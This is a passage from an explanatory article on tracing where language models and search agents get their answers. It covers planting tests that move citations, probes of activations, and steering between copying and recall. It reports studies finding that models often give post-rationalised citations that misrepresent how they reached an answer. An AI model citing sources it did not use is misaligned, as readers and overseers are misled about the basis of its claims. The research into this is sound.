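| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 70.7% of runs |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 34.6% of runs |

The results for DeepEyes are consistent, since its tool didn't improve accuracy and random images did no harm. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B look contradictory, because it apparently didn't use the images in most runs but did terribly when they were random. However, a wrong tool result can ruin an answer even when the right result isn't needed. The explanation is probably that the model's confidence was usually high before its first call, so a real image had little to add, while a random image clearly didn't match its request. It often detected the mismatch and called the tool again, and 59.2% of its runs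 reached the limit on calls.

Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3 also did far worse with random images than without tools, as the search agents did when their evidence was missing. Part of the drop came from runs that ended without an answer. Forcing the models to answer at the limit improved accuracy, but it stayed well below normal. For these agents, the drop from corrupting every result reflects how they react to a broken tool as well as how they use a working one.

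The Calling Without Looking category also includes some runs in which the model did use the image. If a real image moves the model towards a wrong option, its visual evidence gain is negative and so falls below the 0.01 threshold. A run with only such calls is placed in the category even though the image changed the model's preference. This probably happened more than occasionally, since the average gain on Qwen3-VL-8B's incorrect runs was −0.20. Using the size of the change, regardless of direction, would separate misleading images from ignored ones.

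Wang and colleagues don't claim that search agents follow the same pattern, but their method could be applied to them. A tester could keep an agent's query, replace one retrieved page with a page of the same length about another town's library, and compare the model's probability of answering "Ruth Okkonen" with each page. Unlike in the document-deletion replays, the agent couldn't continue searching, so a different later query couldn't affect the result. But this test wouldn't count the contribution of a page that only told the agent what to search for next, and it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide.

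## Can citations or internal activations reveal the source?

The tests described so far compare an agent's normal run with one in which the tester has removed or changed something. A tester would need only a single run if citations or activations showed where an answer came from. Citations come with the answer, and anyone running an open model can record its activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it writes.

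### Citations that support an answer the model already had

In the earlier example about Germany's capital, the model may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then cited a document that supported it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, which means citing a passage that the model did not use to reach its answer.

Checking whether the cited passage supports the answer won't expose such a citation, because the passage often does support it. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a model really used the document it cites, adding irrelevant text to the prompt shouldn't change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. In December 2024 they introduced a test based on this idea, which we will call the planting test. It copies a few words from the model's answer into another document and checks whether the model then cites that document.

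The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations. When they planted the words in a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 55% for documents the model had already cited for something else, and 57% for documents it had judged relevant but not cited. The paper's claim that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised comes from this last group.

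These percentages seem to cover only the reruns in which the model repeated its original statement, which it did 63% to 70% of the time. If so, 57% of those reruns is about 36% to 40% of all reruns in that group.

### Moving a citation with four words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on smaller models and added a control. Their main version works like this:

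1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program picks the four consecutive words with the most characters from one sentence and adds them to the end of a passage that the answer did not cite.
3. The model answers again, with everything else in the prompt unchanged.
4. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original one and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

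One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him that mentions the role. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

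The control measures how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words:

effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

In the main version, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always chooses its most likely next token, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage. In another version, the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one retrieved for a different question. Without planted words, the models cited this passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

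The control makes a big difference when the answer already cites the passage for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited such passages somewhere in its answer every time, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited. The 79% to 90% rate after planting is therefore not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations for the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% concerns the same kind of document, so it could be too high if it includes citations for other statements.

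Khan and Bhuyan ran the main version on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on three search agents that other researchers trained from it by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers and, for one agent, R-Search, steps in its search, but it did not reward citations. The table shows how often planting moved the citation.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
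| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was much better than the base model. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. A seven-point improvement would have halved the rate on Natural Questions. It was impossible on RAGTruth, where the base rate was only 2.9%, but the estimates there are more precise. The only statistically clear change was a worsening on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate rose by 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8).

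The researchers turned off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how the agents cite pages from their own searches. The agents also differed in how often they declined to answer. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the rates being compared cover somewhat different questions.

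### What does a moved citation show?

The Ledger example shows that a model can choose a citation by matching words. A reader who followed the new citation would find the words of the answer there, but not the information that originally supported it. Such a citation isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

Khan and Bhuyan say that the answer came from the model's memory, but the planting test doesn't establish that. The article about Ledger was in the prompt both times, so the model may have taken his name from it each time and then chosen a citation by matching similar words.

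The planted words may also change what the passage supports. Khan and Bhuyan told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage contained part of the claim. They acknowledge that citing it could count as following the instructions, and they did not check by hand how often this reading applies. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their test, which assumes the inserted text doesn't change where the model gets its answer.

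A citation that stays in place is also weak evidence. A model could remember that Okkonen designed the library, write her name, and then carefully find the passage that supports this. Four stray words in another passage wouldn't change its citation, but the citation would still be post-rationalised. The 14.0% on Natural Questions is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of post-rationalised citations.

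### Does the model choose its citation separately?

A model's internal activations can help show whether its answer and citation depend on the same processing. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see how the output changes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They measured whether the model was more likely to start a citation after its answer or to end the sentence.

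The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the question and the document named the same thing. The word "Uganda" appears in the question in both runs, but swapping the activations at that word was enough to restore or remove the citation. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. Strengthening by 20% the parts of the model involved in this decision restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers.

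Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with producing its answer. They did not trace how it produced the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. One sign of overlap is that strengthening the same parts of the model also raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 55% to 64%.

### Do remembered answers get citations?

A conflict test can show whether a model cites sources for answers it gives from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a year, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They treated an answer as remembered if it kept the original number. By this measure, 1.2% to 15.7% of answers came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers had a citation, about the same rate as for answers that followed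 the passages.

The first version of this test gave rates roughly twice as high because it changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A model could still read the correct year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would wrongly count its answer as remembered.

Abbas and colleagues also used four programs that check whether a passage supports a claim. None separated remembered answers from the others better than chance. The researchers explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect support checks to fail on ordinary text, but it can't explain this result, because they had removed the original number from every passage. If an answer gives 2016 and the cited passage now contains 2029, a good support check should detect the mismatch. The result may show only that these programs are bad at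 detecting changed dates.

The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. Their AUROC averaged 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen remembered answer above a randomly chosen answer from the passages.

However, these methods mostly detected whether the model had memorized the fact. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without passages for 220 claims, but followed the altered passages on 191 of them. On these 220 claims, the AUROC of the researchers' own method fell to 0.65. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the method measures what the model had memorized rather than what it used to answer. They worked only with the model's output probabilities, and its activations may contain more information.

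### Training a probe on cases with one source

A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a property from a model's activations. To train one to recognise an answer's source, researchers need examples whose source they already know. Brink and colleagues built the AttriWiki dataset from the one-source examples described earlier, in which they deleted a name only if the model already knew it.

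GPT-4o-mini edited the passages and added an unfinished sentence to each, such as "The architect of the library is called", for the model to complete. When a passage kept the name, GPT-4o-mini removed a different one, so that the probe couldn't identify the source just by detecting that something was missing.

Brink and colleagues did this for three models of seven to eight billion parameters, with about 24,000 to 27,000 examples each. They recorded activations at the first token of the model's completion and at the last token of the name. Their main probe takes a weighted average of the activations at all layers and turns it into a probability:

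h̄ = Σₗ αₗ hₗ

p = σ(w · h̄ + b)

Here hₗ is the list of activations at layer l, and αₗ is the weight for that layer. Training sets αₗ, w and b. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the name came from memory. The probes gave most weight to the models' middle and upper-middle layers.

The researchers scored the probes by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. F1 is high when a classifier finds most examples with a label and seldom applies that label wrongly. The best probes reached 0.96 at the last token of the name. At the first token, the main probe scored between 0.91 and 0.92. Classifiers that saw only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording can help predict the source, but the activations predict it much better.

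The text-only classifiers did not see which name the model gave. A program that checked whether that name appeared in the passage would separate AttriWiki's two groups almost perfectly, since the passage contains the name in only one of them. CvT makes the same kind of check. A high score on AttriWiki therefore doesn't show that a probe does better than name matching, and the more informative results come from other data.

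### Does the probe detect use or presence?

Brink and colleagues tested the main probe, without further training, on two other datasets. SQuAD is a reading test whose passages contain the answers, and WebQuestions has questions without passages. The researchers also changed the SQuAD passages to see what the probe was responding to.

| Test | Does the passage answer the question? | Most common label | Share with that label |
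|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, answer not known without the passage | Yes | Context | 92% to nearly 100% |
| WebQuestions | No passage | Memory | 96% to nearly 100% |
| Known answer, unrelated passage | No | Memory | 92% |
| Known answer, unrelated passage containing the answer's words | No | Memory | 72% |
| Known answer, passage that also gives it | Yes | Context | 87% |

The unrelated passages show that the probe doesn't just detect whether there is a passage, and the last row shows that it doesn't just detect whether the model can answer from memory. But we would also expect this whole pattern from a probe that detects whether the passage contains the answer, even if the model doesn't use it.

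Cases where the passage contradicts the model's memory are a better test. A probe that detected only whether the passage contained an answer would label them all the same. The probe instead scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe trained on such conflicts, so it must respond to something about the answer the model chose.

That could just be whether the chosen answer repeats a word from the passage. The probe reads activations at the first token of the answer, when the model has already begun to write it. The fourth row is some evidence against this explanation, since the probe usually classified the answer as "memory" even when the answer's words were in the passage. But it was wrong in more than a quarter of those cases, and a more flexible probe was right only 54% of the time.

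The probe's performance also varied by topic. The probe for Mistral-7B scored 0.84 on conflicts about geography but 0.37 on conflicts about companies and their products. Brink and colleagues explain that AttriWiki contains almost no facts about which company owns which product.

### When the passage and memory agree

The last row of the table is the hard case for CvT, because the model could have answered from memory or from the passage. The probe labelled 87.1% of these answers as coming from context. The researchers can't tell how many of those labels are right, because they don't know where the answers came from.

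The label could mean that the model copied the name without using its memory, or that both sources contributed and the activations looked more like the context examples than the memory examples. It could also mean only that the passage answered the question. AttriWiki can't distinguish between these possibilities because none of its training examples has two sources. For the same reason, a p of 0.3 doesn't mean that memory supplied 30% of the answer. If either source alone would have produced the answer, neither label would be fully right.

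The activations that indicate each source may also change with the prompt. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between words, and earlier work had identified some that seemed to favour either context or memory. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that half of the strongest "context heads" in one kind of conflict between the two acted as "memory heads" in another. A probe trained on prompts with only one source may therefore misclassify activations when both are present.

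Two papers provide some more direct evidence about agreement. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) used causal tracing on 50 facts from a set of known facts. This method corrupts part of the prompt, restores the activations at one place, and measures how far the correct answer recovers. In Llama-2 7B, restoring the activations for the subject of the question had an average effect of 0.2 without a passage and 0.0375 with one. The researchers concluded that the model hardly uses its memory when it has a passage. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found a similar drop on more than 1,200 facts and traced information passing directly from the answer in the passage to the end of the prompt.

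These results make copying a plausible explanation for the 87.1%, but the first study's comparison isn't equal. The researchers corrupted both the subject and the whole passage when there was a passage, but only the subject when there wasn't. Restoring one place could easily help less after more corruption, even if the model relied on its memory just as much.

### Does changing the activations change the answer?

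A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many smaller features and switched some of them off. Switching off features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, while the model's output changed much more often when the features were ones that both relied on. To show that a source probe has found something that affects the answer, researchers therefore need to change the activations it reads and check whether the answer changes.

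Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed models' activations to move them between copying and recall. They averaged a model's activations on sentences that gave a false answer to a question, and on sentences that mentioned the same false answer in an irrelevant setting. They then used the difference between the two averages to push the model towards copying or recall. They tested Gemma2-2B on PopQA, a set of factual questions. When a passage gave a false answer, pushing the model towards recall raised its rate of correct answers from near zero to as much as 66%. When a passage only mentioned a false answer, pushing the model towards copying made it repeat that answer in up to 34% of cases, and in up to 38% on a second set of questions.

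Farahani and colleagues describe copying as easier to induce than recall because it took a push only a tenth as strong and worked from several places in the prompt. The push towards recall worked only at the false name itself, and its greater strength made the output less fluent. However, it succeeded about twice as often as the push towards copying on PopQA.

Strongly steering a model's activations may change its answer without showing how it normally chooses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes between changing information the model then uses and biasing it towards a particular output. The strongest evidence about how the model normally chooses comes from an experiment that swaps activation values the model produced by itself.

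That experiment, in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026), varied how authoritative a false claim sounded. One prompt said that the grass was "definitely purple", and another called the same claim an unverified rumour. Models followed the confident claim much more often. Using prompts in which the claim was true and so agreed with memory, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separated confident from doubtful wording. They then swapped the activation values along that direction, at eight layers, between paired prompts containing the same false claim.

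They measured the result as

gap closure = [(rise after the confident value replaces the doubtful one) + (fall after the doubtful value replaces the confident one)] / original gap

The rise, the fall and the gap are all measured by how often the model follows the false claim. Gap closure was 68% for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues say the swaps reproduce 30% to 68% of the shift between sources. But the formula adds two effects, each of which could close the whole gap, so a complete explanation would score 200%. On average, each swap closed about 34% of the gap for Qwen, 28% for Llama and 15% for OLMo.

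This is still good evidence that these activations help determine which source a model follows, especially for Qwen. The evidence is weaker for Llama and OLMo because some control directions designed to resemble the models' usual activations had effects nearly as large. The direction represents how authoritative a claim sounds, which is only one influence on the choice, so a source probe may be detecting something else.

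The same study shows that a direction in a model's activations can identify a property accurately even when swapping values along it at a single layer has little effect on the model's behaviour. A direction learned from facts about countries identified the authority of claims about US states almost perfectly, and vice versa, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Swapping values along it at a single layer had a maximum effect of only 0.038, although changing the wording changed how often the model followed the claim by more than 45 percentage points. Swapping at several layers might have had a larger effect, as it did with colours, but Shih and colleagues did not test that.

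Like conflict tests, these interventions can't show a change of source when the passage and memory give the same answer. Shih and colleagues learned their direction from prompts where the two sources agreed, but they could measure its effect on the choice of source only on prompts where the sources conflicted.

In the Port Ansel case, a tester could weaken copying and recall separately and measure how much each change lowers the probability of "Ruth Okkonen". A large drop after weakening copying would suggest that the model was using the page. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because the model might recall the name only after the tester had weakened copying.
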